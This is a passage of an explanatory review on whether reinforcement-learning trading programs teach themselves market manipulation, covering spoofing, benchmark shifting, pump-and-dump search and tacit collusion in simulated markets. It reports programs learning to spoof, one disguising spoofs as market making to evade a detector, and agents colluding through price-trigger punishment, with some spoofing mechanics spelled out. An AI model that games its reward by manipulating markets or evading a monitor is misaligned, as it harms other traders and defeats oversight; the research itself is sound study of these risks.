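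A language model may learn that buying can raise a price without any of this, because its training text describes pump-and-dumps. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a trading program that combines both kinds of learning and also writes social media posts.

### What happens when a backtested program trades in size

A program can distort prices even if it has learned nothing about its effect on them. In the profit formula for a backtest, doubling every trade doubles the profit, so a program with a good backtest is likely to place large or frequent orders unless its developers set a limit. *LOB-Bench* (2025) notes that the usual assumption of no market impact fails for such orders.

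Mizuta and colleagues gave a momentum trader a single number to adjust, the period over which it measured the trend. If the price had risen over that period, it held 100 shares, and if the price had fallen, it sold 100 short. The other 1,000 traders ordered one share at a time. The momentum trader chose its period by backtesting on prices from a market in which it had not traded, and then entered that market, where its trades changed the prices.

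It then repeated the backtest on the new prices, chose a new period and traded again. After 50 rounds it was still cycling through periods it had chosen before. When it traded with the period it had reached by then, price swings were larger than in the same market without it. Every round used the same random numbers, so its own trades caused all the changes.

Any distortion in the first round would not count as autonomous manipulation, because the program chose its period using prices that its trades had not affected. From the second round onwards, the prices it used included the effects of its earlier trades. Many firms retrain their programs on recent data, and if a program trades enough to move the market, that data includes its own impact. Repeated backtesting then becomes slow and confused trial and error in the real market.

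In this experiment, the process didn't lead to a stable scheme, and a program with one adjustable number could hardly have carried out a pump-and-dump. A firm that runs many different strategies and gives more money to those with the best live results would be choosing them by results that include the full effect of their trades on prices. If one of the strategies happened to profit by distorting prices, the firm could expand it without knowing why it worked.

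Small programs at separate firms can also add up to a large one. In *Is an investor stolen their profits by mimic investors?*, Mizuta and Yagi (2026) added growing numbers of traders with the same simple strategy to an artificial market. Adding trend followers made prices less stable and raised those traders' profits, while adding traders who relied on fundamental value had the opposite effects. Several firms could therefore each run a trend-following program that looks too small to matter, and together make prices less stable and earn more from it. Their backtests would not reveal this if they used prices recorded before the programs started trading.

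## How simple can the learning program be?

Mizuta's search ran its simulated market 15 million times to find a pump-and-dump, and the strategies it tested did not respond to the market while trading. A program that checks the market before each order can learn with much less practice. In a 2022 experiment, a program with a table of at most 768 numbers learned to spoof in ten simulated trading days.

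Much of the idea that a profit-seeking program might teach itself to manipulate markets comes from a few experiments published between 2015 and 2023. Most used very small learning programs, and they differ in how much of the manipulation the designers supplied.

### From ready-made spoofs to ordinary orders

The learning program in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had the least to discover. It moves around a small grid whose cells stand for different mixes of two contracts. Prices are rising, so the goal is the corner with the most contracts. The program can't enter one cell because too few people are selling the contract it would need. It has nine possible actions: four honest trades, a spoofing version of each, and waiting. A spoof normally costs the same as an honest trade and moves the obstacle to another cell.

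Here the program receives the complete rules of the grid instead of learning by trial and error. It works out the best action for each situation by value iteration, a calculation that passes the value of the goal back to the cells that lead to it. Spoofing was among the best actions in seven of the eight situations, but in six of those an honest action was equally good. In the seventh, where the trader stood next to the obstacle, spoofing took it to the goal in two steps, while the honest route took four.

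Spoofing disappeared when the researchers raised the penalty for it from 1 to 4.53. The layout of the grid explains this number. The program counts a reward one step away at 95% of its value. If the trader earns 1 per step forever after reaching the goal, the two-step route is worth 17.1 minus the penalty for spoofing, and the four-step route is worth 12.58. The four-step route is therefore better once the penalty exceeds 4.52. A different grid would need a different penalty, so the result is weak evidence about what would deter a real trader.

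Making spoofs unreliable worked less well. Even when a spoof had only a 10% chance of moving the obstacle, it was still among the best actions in some situations. The results were similar for pinging, in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost at once to detect large hidden orders. Pinging disappeared when its cost reached 4.91.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also simulated trading over 92-day periods with the closing prices of two US share indexes. Spoofing earned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. The gap between the first two is small relative to their standard deviations of about 6 percentage points. Recorded prices can't react to a spoof, so the researchers had to assume its effect. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be the best choice in other grids.

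In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave the learning program no ready-made spoof. The experiment used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator that Byrd had developed with Maria Hybinette and Tucker Balch. In ABIDES, programmed traders send messages to a simulated exchange, with delays that make some traders faster than others.

The market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed random orders, each around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own estimates. The last ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book.

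The learner used Q-learning and saw the market as seven yes-or-no facts:

- whether it owned shares
- whether it had bought them at a good price
- whether buying now looked cheap
- whether selling now would reach its profit target
- whether its loss had passed a limit
- whether it had unfilled orders
- whether the market had moved since it placed them

These facts allowed at most 128 situations. In each, the program could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its waiting orders, replace them, or do nothing. The table therefore had at most 128 × 6 = 768 cells. The reward was the profit or loss in dollars when the program sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange.

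After ten days of training, the program made an average profit of $120,997 a day with orders of 1,500 shares, compared with $517 for a hand-written honest strategy in the same market.

### How one lucky order becomes a strategy

Q-learning can reach this result without representing what other traders believe. After each action, the program updates one cell of its table:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (reward + discount × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

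In Byrd's experiment, the rate is 1 the first time the program tries an action in a given situation, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third, and it never falls below 1/10. Suppose all estimates start at zero, each message costs 1 and the discount is 0.9. The program owns shares, has no waiting orders and can't yet sell at its target profit.

1. By chance, it offers to buy a large number of shares just below the current price. The fast traders take this as a sign of demand and bid the price up. The program can now sell at its target, but it has no experience of this new situation, so every estimate there is still zero. The estimate for placing the order becomes −1, which makes the order look like a waste of money.
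2. The program happens to sell its shares and makes 100, minus the fee. The estimate for selling in this situation becomes 99.
3. Later, the program is back in the first situation. It usually picks actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others, and it places the large buy order again. The price rises again. This time the next situation has a best estimate of 99, so the order counts as −1 + 0.9 × 99 = 88.1. At a rate of 1/2, its estimate jumps from −1 to 43.55.
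4. If the same thing happens a third time, the estimate rises to 58.4. The program now places the order more often, which gives it more chances to confirm the pattern.

The large buy order is still waiting after the sale. If the price falls back and somebody accepts the order, the program can lose a lot of money, which lowers the value it assigns to leaving the order in place. Cancelling the order costs only 1. The program can therefore learn each part of a spoof separately and still end up carrying out the whole sequence.

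The price sometimes rises on its own, so a large order has to do better than waiting. Suppose the price reaches the target after eight out of ten large orders but after only three out of ten steps in which the program waits. If missing the target is worth nothing, the order is worth about 70 and waiting about 27.

This kind of learning can fail because of a small detail, such as whether the rewards are scaled. Byrd tested a version that was exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher estimated rewards. Restricted to honest actions, the program earned $405 a day with scaled rewards but lost $58 a day with unscaled ones. Byrd suggests that large early rewards may have skewed its choices.

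### What the designers supplied

Byrd did not reward spoofing or give the program an action for it. Before the learning runs, however, Byrd had written a spoofing strategy that used the same inputs and actions as the program and checked that it made money, so the program only had to find something similar in the table.

The program also didn't choose the size of its passive buy orders. Its average daily profit rose from $23,644 with orders of 750 shares to a peak at 1,500 shares, then fell to $61,764 at 2,500. A program that also had to learn the best size would have needed a larger table and more training.

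Speed probably helped too. The program's messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while messages from the fastest of the ten order-book traders took at least 21 millionths, over 600 times as long. That advantage gives a spoofer a better chance of cancelling an order before anyone accepts it. The program still had occasional very large losses, which Byrd attributes to spoof orders that were accidentally filled.

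With orders of 2,500 shares, the program's success cost the ten order-book traders a total of about $7 million a day. The program gained less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders. A spoofer's profit can therefore be a poor measure of how much it disturbs a market.

The restricted program is the most useful comparison. It had the same inputs and learning method, but it could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and could not leave an order waiting or cancel one. It earned $405 a day and didn't spoof. Removing those actions prevented the manipulation without making the learner less capable.

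### Penalising a program for spoofing

A firm might want its program to still be able to use those actions honestly. Byrd trained a small neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations. The training data contained about 1.7 million sequences, about 54,000 of them from the hand-written spoofer. The network gave each new sequence a score between 0 and 1. In a test on about half a million other sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

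Byrd used the score in two ways. Under reward shaping, the program received only part of any profit:

reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 would count as only $100. The other method, action reranking, was applied before the program acted. The recogniser scored the recent sequence with each possible action added, and the program became less likely to choose actions that made the sequence look more like spoofing.

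| Program | Average spoofing score | Average daily profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Restricted actions | 0.000 | $405 |

The recogniser therefore cut the program's profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concludes that the penalised programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But they still earned around 50 times as much as the restricted program, and much of the harm to the order-book traders remained. Together, those ten traders lost about $14,000 a day in a market with the restricted program and about $770,000 a day with action reranking. The program may have found a legitimate use for its extra actions, or it may have found a way to mislead the order-book traders that the recogniser missed.

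Byrd warns that this method can only discourage behaviour that the recogniser detects. The final recogniser used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was to buy or sell, not its size or price. Its training examples of spoofing all came from one family of hand-written strategies.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an experiment in another simulator, in which a generative model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell. When the researchers trained a detector against the model, it eventually had to switch to genuine market making to avoid detection. This suggests that a detector works better if it keeps learning along with the model.

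### Spoofing as the best strategy for a market maker

Byrd's order-book traders were programmed to react to waiting orders. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) used measurements from Nasdaq instead. Its program is a market maker whose only inputs are its own holding and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. The book is buy-heavy when the best bid has more than twice as many shares waiting as the best ask.

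The program can place a small or large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders disappear before the next step, so it doesn't need an action to cancel them. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty that grows with the square of its holding. If holdings range from −5 to 5, as in the paper's charts, the table needs only 213 cells.

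The manipulation takes two steps. The program first places a large buy order, which makes the order book buy-heavy. It then places a sell order, which is more likely to trade because other traders expect the price to rise and send more buy orders. For Cisco shares in April 2023, a sell order at the best ask had a 10.1% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was neutral and a 17.7% chance when it was buy-heavy.

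The number of shares needed to tilt the book differs widely between stocks. Microsoft had about 115 shares waiting on each side on average, so about 125 more on the buy side would have made its book buy-heavy. Cisco's book would have required about 2,000 more. But tilting Microsoft's book had less effect, because the chance of a sale within five seconds was already 58.4% and rose only to 62.9%.

Cartea and colleagues prove that, for some sizes of the holding penalty, manipulation is part of the best strategy when an imbalanced order book has its usual effect on the chance of a trade and two other conditions hold. Sell orders must be more likely to trade than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse must hold when it is sell-heavy. All six stocks they tested met both conditions, whether the program acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

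The proof also shows that the program won't manipulate in this way if the penalty for holding shares is high enough, because the risk that somebody accepts the large order then outweighs the benefit. Manipulation also stops being worthwhile as the spread approaches zero, because the program can then adjust its holding cheaply with immediate trades.

The model makes large orders unusually attractive because they tilt the order book but carry no more risk than small ones, since at most one unit of an order can trade. In the basic version, the tilt always works. For most of the stocks, the result still holds with a success rate between 50% and 80%, depending on the stock, but Cisco and Intel need a rate between 80% and 96%.

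The definition of spoofing is also broad. It covers any large order that the program follows with an order on the other side, even if the program benefits when the large order trades. This happened in an example with Amazon shares, because the program could then resell quickly in the tilted book. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, calls the wider pattern quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker prefers the large order not to trade, which excludes the Amazon example.

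The proof concerns the best strategy and assumes that the learning program finds it, so it doesn't show how much practice that takes. The paper's experiment with two Q-learning programs doesn't show this either, because both began with a strategy that the researchers had already calculated. The experiment does show that such programs can adapt to each other. In one case, they traded Cisco shares in half-second steps, each starting with four units. Before they learned together, each manipulated the book about nine times in 50 steps. Afterwards, one had stopped and the other manipulated it about 15 times. The first could now benefit from the second's large orders.

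### Moving a benchmark with one number

Spoofing depends on traders who react to the order book. A program that gains from a higher or lower benchmark doesn't need such traders. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) showed this with a strategy that involved no learning.

The simulated market had ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, all trading one unit at a time over 10,000 steps. The ordinary traders relied on noisy estimates of the asset's value and didn't try to infer anything from past orders. At the end, the simulator calculated the benchmark as the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator gained 40 for each point the benchmark moved in its favor.

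The manipulator traded like the others but shifted its order prices by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its outside position. The researchers tried shifts of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 in a market where the asset was worth about 100,000. They looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader could gain by switching to another option. Every market they explored had an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500. It lost money on its trades but gained more from the benchmark.

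Here the designers supplied nearly everything, including the direction in which to shift prices. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning. Again, the manipulator earned less in the market and much more from the benchmark, partly at the expense of anyone with the opposite outside position. The network could learn to shift prices without being given a rule for doing so, but the researchers still gave it the outside position that made this profitable.

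### What later work adds

Researchers tested some of the assumptions behind these results in 2025 and 2026. García Arenas extended the market-maker model to limited trading periods, prices with a trend, orders at several prices, and large orders in which more than one unit can trade. Manipulation could still be the best strategy in each case. Fabre and Challet's analysis of cryptocurrency orders suggests that real order books also offer opportunities for manipulation.

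Zhou and colleagues' smaller neural network learned to manipulate the market with even less information than Byrd's program had, though its market strongly favoured manipulation.

In their review of earlier studies, Kurshan and colleagues conclude that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". That is too strong an estimate of how common spoofing would be. Byrd had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in the simulated market, and two of the review's three authors helped build that simulator. In a 2026 study, every method that Tsaknaki and colleagues tried failed at high volatility.

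### The smallest program that works

| Experiment | Size of the learner | Information needed | Actions needed | Market feature exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | 8 situations × 9 actions, solved by calculation | Its position on the grid and the full rules | Ready-made spoofs | Spoofs that remove an obstacle to trading |
| Byrd | At most 768 table cells | Seven yes-or-no facts | Buy, sell, place a waiting order, cancel | Fast traders who predict prices from the order book |
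| Cartea and colleagues | 213 table cells for holdings from −5 to 5 | Its holding and the tilt of the book | Small and large limit orders that expire | A tilted book that makes orders on the other side trade sooner |
| Shearer and colleagues | One number chosen from five; no learning | An estimate of value and the direction of its outside position | Single-unit limit orders | A benchmark based on trade prices |

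The learning program can be very simple if people choose its inputs well. A few hundred stored numbers can be enough for spoofing, and a single adjustable number for moving a benchmark. But programs this small rely on knowledge their designers built in. Byrd's program didn't have to learn that its profit target and waiting orders mattered, because both were among its seven inputs. A program given the raw order book would have to find useful patterns itself, and would probably need a larger model or more training.

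Spoofing depends more on the actions available to a program than on the program's size. A spoofer has to place orders that other traders can see and withdraw them, or let them expire, before they trade. Limiting the size of the learner would do little to stop spoofing, since many legitimate trading programs are larger than these learners. Restricting the learner's orders can work, as it did in Byrd's experiment, but it also rules out the many legitimate strategies that depend on placing and cancelling limit orders.

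## How much price noise can a manipulating program cope with?

When a program learns from its profits and losses, some of those results are due to chance. The smaller the gain from a manipulation, and the more the price moves for other reasons, the more often the program has to try the manipulation before the gain can be distinguished from chance.

The four-share round trip with square-root impact gives an idea of the numbers. The trader buys four shares one at a time, sells them together and earns 4. Suppose that after each purchase a random shock with standard deviation σ also moves the price. The trader holds one share when the first shock comes, two at the second, three at the third and four at the fourth, so

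profit = 4 + shock₁ + 2 × shock₂ + 3 × shock₃ + 4 × shock₄

If the shocks are independent, the variance of the profit is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)σ² = 30σ², and its standard deviation is about 5.5σ. Over N round trips, the average profit has a standard error of 5.5σ/√N. By the usual convention, a gain is detectable when it is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which requires

N = (1.96 × 5.48σ / 4)² ≈ 7.2σ²

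The trader needs about 7 round trips to detect the gain when σ = 1, and about 720 when σ = 10. These counts give only a 50% chance of detecting it, because the measured average falls below 4 half the time. An 80% chance takes about twice as many round trips.

A learning program doesn't wait for statistical significance, since it shifts a little towards whatever has paid so far. But at σ = 10 a single round trip makes money only 53% of the time, so the program's early lessons are wrong almost as often as they are right. (Mizuta's search avoided this problem by reusing the same random numbers.)

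### A learner against a rival that knows the formula

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested how volatility affects the search for a profitable manipulation in the strongly curved market described earlier (δ = 0.1). A trader has 21 steps, can buy or sell up to 15 shares at each one, and must finish holding none.

The learning program uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of deep reinforcement learning for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network, the actor, chooses how much to trade. A second, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow, and training shifts the actor towards trades with higher estimates. Both networks are small, with three layers of 64 nodes. The actor's only inputs are the time step, its holding and the current price. It trains on 500 episodes of 21 steps, with random changes to its trades that shrink over time.

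The rival method calculates the best round trip from the correct impact formula. It has to estimate δ, θ (the size of permanent impact) and κ (the temporary cost) from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases of 1 to 20 shares over 21 steps.

The researchers ran all these tests at three levels of volatility. They based the highest, 0.0168, on the price movements of Microsoft shares in April 2018. The other two, 0.0030 and 0.0020, are about a sixth and an eighth of that.

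Noise made the curvature very hard to estimate. At the lowest volatility, 5,000 purchases gave a δ of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, close to the true value of 0.1. At the middle level, the estimate was 0.48 with a standard error of 0.22. At the highest level, 500 purchases gave 0.99 with a standard error of 1.88. A trader who relied on the last estimate would think impact was almost linear and find little to exploit.

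Tsaknaki and colleagues then tried each strategy in 1,000 new simulated round trips. They repeated the rival's whole procedure 100 times, because its results depended heavily on which purchases it happened to learn from. For comparison, they added two strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market.

| Average profit per round trip | σ = 0.0020 | σ = 0.0030 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
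| Best two-speed strategy, market known | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Numerical optimiser, market known | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| Learning program, 500 episodes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Rival, 5,000 purchases | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.4082 |
| Rival, 500 purchases | −0.1071 | −0.2562 | −0.5942 |

At low volatility, the rival did better than the learner if it had 5,000 purchases to learn from, ten times the learner's number of episodes. At intermediate volatility, the learner did better. Its profit was 2.3 standard errors above zero, while the rival's profit with 5,000 purchases differed significantly from zero in only 5% of 100 repetitions, the rate expected by chance. At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit.

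The learner's win at intermediate volatility is less certain than it looks. The gap between 0.0005 and 0.0001 is less than two standard errors. The learner's lead over the rival with 500 purchases is very large, but that rival had an avoidable weakness.

### Why the rival lost so much

The rival's big losses come mostly from its estimate of κ, the temporary cost, and hardly at all from its estimate of the curvature. The true κ is 0.0003. At the highest volatility, an estimate from 500 purchases has a standard error of about 0.0017, so it is negative about 43% of the time. With a negative κ, trading itself appears profitable, so an optimiser that uses the estimate uncorrected buys or sells 15 shares at almost every step, which actually costs about 1.35 per round trip.

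Multiplying 1.35 by 43% gives an average loss of 0.58, and the reported loss was 0.59. The same calculation for the rival's other three losing cases gives 0.40, 0.23 and 0.10, against reported losses of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.11. So occasional absurd estimates explain nearly all of these losses.

A competent trader would not accept a negative trading cost. In this market, the trader could find κ exactly, without statistics, by comparing the price paid with the market price just before the trade, because the price paid contains no new noise. The rival lost this information by using only the starting price, the final price and the average price of each purchase, whereas the learner's reward contained the exact temporary cost of every trade. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trial and error copes with noise better than a well-built model does.

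An optimiser can turn an estimation error into very large trades. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found a related danger for ordinary traders who forecast prices well but use the wrong impact model. Traders who think impact is more curved than it is, or fades faster, trade too much and can lose money even though their forecast is right. The opposite errors only shrink their profits. The paper recommends assuming slightly less curvature than the best estimate. A manipulator who took this advice would trade less, because manipulation profits come from the curvature.

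### No profit, or a profit too small to see?

At the highest volatility, even the strategies with complete knowledge of the market failed the test. The two-speed strategy's average profit was 0.0032, with a standard error of 0.0046. Its expected profit is about 0.001 at every volatility, because the random shocks average zero, but the test had too few trials to detect it.

Detecting that profit would take about 1,000 round trips at the lowest volatility, 2,300 at the middle level and 74,000 at the highest. The highest volatility corresponds to round trips lasting 0.39 of a trading day, so 74,000 of them in a single stock would take more than a century. A firm that traded 1,000 such stocks at once could finish in about 29 trading days if the stocks' random price movements were independent.

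The paper's abstract states that at high volatility "all methods are unable to identify manipulation opportunities". This is fair for the rival, which lost heavily, but doesn't seem to fit the learner. In the paper's results, the standard deviation of the learner's profit was about 2.6 times σ in all three markets, so it must have held positions of about the same size in each.

Those positions imply that the learner bought about 0.05 shares per step, if it bought at an even rate for 20 steps and then sold everything. The two-speed formula gives such a strategy an expected profit of about 0.0005 at any volatility, which matches what the learner earned in the two calmer markets. The learner seems to have traded much the same way at high volatility, where 1,000 tests could not show whether the trades were profitable.

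The program probably learns this strategy from losses, which are much larger than the profit and so easier to detect. In this market, buying 15 shares at each of 20 steps and selling them all at the end loses about 28 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 13.5 even at the highest volatility. A program can therefore learn to make smaller trades long before it can detect a gain of 0.0005. The signal gets weaker as the trades shrink, but any steady buying rate below about 0.14 shares per step has a positive expected profit in this market.

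### What did the program find for itself?

That calculation assumes the final sale will happen, and the program could rely on it too. At the last step, the simulation sold whatever the program held, so the program didn't have to learn the fast "dump" itself. The researchers had also picked a market where manipulation is profitable, so the result doesn't show how often such opportunities exist.

The reward helped as well. Tsaknaki and colleagues give it as

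reward = price × volume − κ × volume²

where volume is positive for a purchase. Buying costs money, so a reward based on cash flow would subtract the first term. As written, the formula pays the program immediately for buying. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the program learned to sell first and buy back at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. They themselves attribute the direction of the trades to the reward.

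In both versions, the program's first trades brought an immediate reward, so it never had to learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which is the hard part of a pump-and-dump. The experiment therefore tests the program's ability to learn despite noise much more than its ability to plan.

Something in the training other than the reward must have kept the purchases small, though. Taken literally, the reward makes the best purchase at each step equal to the price divided by 2κ. At a price of 100, that would be more than 160,000 shares, against a limit of 15.

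The program's own discovery was modest. It found a suitable trade size and stuck to one direction, while the designers supplied the exit and a reason to start. Early in training, it switched between buying and selling, but over the 500 episodes its trades became smaller and settled into one direction in all four training runs that the paper shows. The profitable buying rates make up less than 1% of the range the program could choose from, and it had no action labelled as manipulation.

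### Other programs that are still learning

The learner in that experiment was the only one in the market. When several programs learn at once, each one moves the price as it experiments, which adds to the noise the others face.

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, measured this effect with one, two or five DDPG traders in simulated markets for ten US stocks. They estimated other investors' demand from real holdings. The DDPG traders' combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the company's market value. During training, each trader put a random share of its wealth, from none to all, into the stock.

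The researchers trained one program alongside rational traders who understood the market, and another alongside programs that were still experimenting. They then tested both against the same opponents. The program trained with the rational traders earned about 0.2% more per period with two small traders and 2.8% more with five large ones.

That comparison changes two things at once, because rational traders don't experiment and also follow different strategies. A second comparison kept the same AI opponents and changed only whether they experimented during training. With five traders and 10% of the market value, the opponents' experiments reduced a program's return by about one percentage point. The program lost another 2.9 points because it was hard to learn the best response to opponents who didn't experiment at all. With only 1% of the market value, the experiments made almost no difference.

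The same problem would affect a manipulator, although Gufler and colleagues did not study manipulation and designed the market so that the programs couldn't learn to coordinate. If other programs' experiments add as much independent noise as the market already has, the variance doubles, and the four-share trader needs about 14 round trips instead of 7. Earlier round trips also become less useful when the other programs change their strategies.

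A program can also get information from other learning programs. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), two programs learned to carry out large trades at low cost in the same market. Neither knew the other's strategy, but when noise was moderate they could infer something about it from price changes. One program sometimes traded faster, which lowered its own costs and raised the other's.

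### What data, capital and repetition can replace

More data reduces the effect of noise, but slowly. If observations are independent, halving the standard error takes four times as many observations. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimated an impact exponent of 0.50, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.66, using 1,012 large orders in Apple shares reconstructed from trading records. Hey and colleagues used about 190,000 futures orders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management and estimated 0.48, with a standard error of 0.025. They had nearly 190 times as much data, and their interval is a little under a third as wide, although the markets and methods also differ.

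A manipulator's profit can depend heavily on how fast price impact fades, which remains uncertain even with that much data. When Hey and colleagues changed their estimate of this speed by a factor of ten, their model's statistical fit fell by less than 2%.

A program doesn't have to generate all this data with its own trades. The artificial metaorders of Maitrier and colleagues, about three million per stock, reproduced the square-root law across a very wide range of order sizes. Public trading records are therefore good for learning the average impact of ordinary orders, but much less useful for judging whether an unusual series of purchases and sales would make money.

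Large traders also learn about their price impact from ordinary trading. In *Adaptive Execution*, Park and Van Roy (2012) simulated a trader who used price forecasts and estimated the impact of each order while trading. The price changes the trader caused had only about 6% of the variance of the random ones. Trading every five minutes, the trader could still learn enough within a few weeks to trade almost optimally.

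A program with a simple estimator can get stuck in this situation. If it overestimates its impact, it trades less, which leaves it with less evidence to correct the mistake. Park and Van Roy reduced this problem by pulling the estimates towards zero and updating them only when the data were informative enough. But their trader had an easier task than a manipulator would. Impact was linear, so the trader had no curvature to estimate, and it was given the rate at which the temporary part of the impact faded.

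A trader with more capital can make the signal stronger by placing larger orders. If the trader in the four-share example buys and sells four times as many shares in each order, square-root impact doubles the price movements. The profit rises eightfold, from 4 to 32, while the noise in the profit only quadruples. At σ = 10, the trader then needs about 180 round trips instead of 720. This works only if other costs stay small. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, where the temporary cost rises with the square of the order size, orders above about 0.03 shares make the two-speed profit harder to detect.

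Traders also need capital to cover losses from bad luck. After 100 of the original round trips at σ = 10, the expected gain is 400 with a standard deviation of about 550, so roughly one trader in four will have lost money. A trader with little capital might have to stop before the strategy becomes profitable.

Repeated trials are easiest to run in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues scored 32,000 versions of their main trading network on average return over three random histories of 2,000 trading days each. This came to about 190 million simulated days and took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The smaller network, with 162 adjustable numbers, needed a quarter as many rounds of training. Noise was not much of an obstacle in this market, however, because the network's daily order at full size was about 3.2 million shares, roughly 17 times the typical random imbalance between the other investors'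 purchases and sales.

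## Does manipulation that needs planning or partners demand more capability?

In most of the experiments so far, one program manipulated a market on its own. Some schemes are easier with partners, because several traders can push a price further than one. But each partner has to buy and sell at the right time without discussing it, and may earn more by cheating the others.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put basic Q-learning programs into one market, where they learned to hold back from competing with each other. In a second study, the same economists gave the programs a planning module, and the programs learned to inflate prices together and then sell. These studies are the most direct evidence that a program's abilities affect the harm it does.

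### Competing or holding back

The first market extends a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period the programs trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, which pays its true value when the period ends. The value averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Two programs receive the exact value before they trade.

Noise traders buy and sell random amounts with standard deviation σᵤ. Another group, which Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive investors, sells when the price is above 1 and buys when it is below, whatever the asset is really worth. Examples are retail investors who follow price charts and pension funds that hedge short-term risks. A market maker sets the price after receiving everyone else's orders. With the main settings, the price works out at almost exactly

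price = 1 + 0.002 × (orders from the two programs and the noise traders)

Suppose the asset is worth 2 and the noise traders do nothing. If each program buys 167 shares, the price is 1.67 and each earns about 56. Neither can earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive benchmark. If the two acted as a cartel, each would buy only 125 shares. The price would be 1.50 and each would earn 62.5.

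The cartel is fragile, because a program that secretly raised its order to about 188 shares would earn 70 and cut the other's profit to 47. Dou and colleagues measure how far the programs get towards the cartel anyway:

share of cartel gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

When noise was low, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competitors. Even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

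Each program's inputs were the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, ten possible values for each asset and 15 possible order sizes, its table had 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 cells, about 60 times as many as Byrd's spoofing program had. The programs did not communicate or receive each other's orders.

### Collusion through punishment

When there is little noise, the last price reveals roughly how much the other program ordered. The programs learned to use this information in four stages:

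1. Early in training, both programs mostly choose at random. Large orders pay well against a random opponent, so their estimated values rise.
2. As the programs experiment less, both place large orders all the time. They compete away much of their profit, and the estimates for large orders fall.
3. Occasional experiments show that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. When both programs place small orders, the next price movement is moderate too, so the pattern sustains itself.
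4. After a strong price movement, large orders still look best. A program that orders too much therefore sets off a spell of large orders from both, which lowers its own profits.

The last step works as a punishment, although neither table represents the other program or a rule it has broken. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

Dou and colleagues tested for it by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a program's average order had no effect on what the programs did next. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led both programs to place larger orders in the next period. The average increases were similar for all three sizes, at most about 5%, and were much smaller one period later.

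The researchers also removed the last price from the programs' inputs, and collusion disappeared and profits fell to the competitive level. The learning method was unchanged, so in this market collusion depended on the programs remembering one number, the last price.

Collusion through price-trigger strategies requires a market with very little noise. In the low-noise simulations, the noise level σᵤ was 0.1, while each program ordered roughly 110 shares on average. Price-trigger strategies dominated only up to a σᵤ of about 2.7, or 2.5% of a typical order.

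### "Artificial stupidity"

When σᵤ was 100, almost as large as a program's average order, the price revealed little about the other program. Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for one period. That program earned more and its rival earned less, but the rival did not respond. Yet both programs normally earned well above the competitive level.

This happened because the programs stopped placing large orders after unlucky results. Suppose a small order always earns 50, while a large one is equally likely to earn 155 or lose 45, for an average gain of 55. After each trade, the program moves its estimate of what that order size earns halfway towards the latest result.

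Suppose the estimate for large orders starts at the correct 55. If the first result is a loss, the estimate drops to 5 and the program switches to small orders, so it collects almost no further evidence about large ones and the mistake remains. If the first result is a gain, the estimate rises to 105, which is too high, but the program keeps placing large orders, and a loss on the next one cuts the estimate to 30. Estimates that are too low therefore tend to stay low, while repeated use corrects those that are too high.

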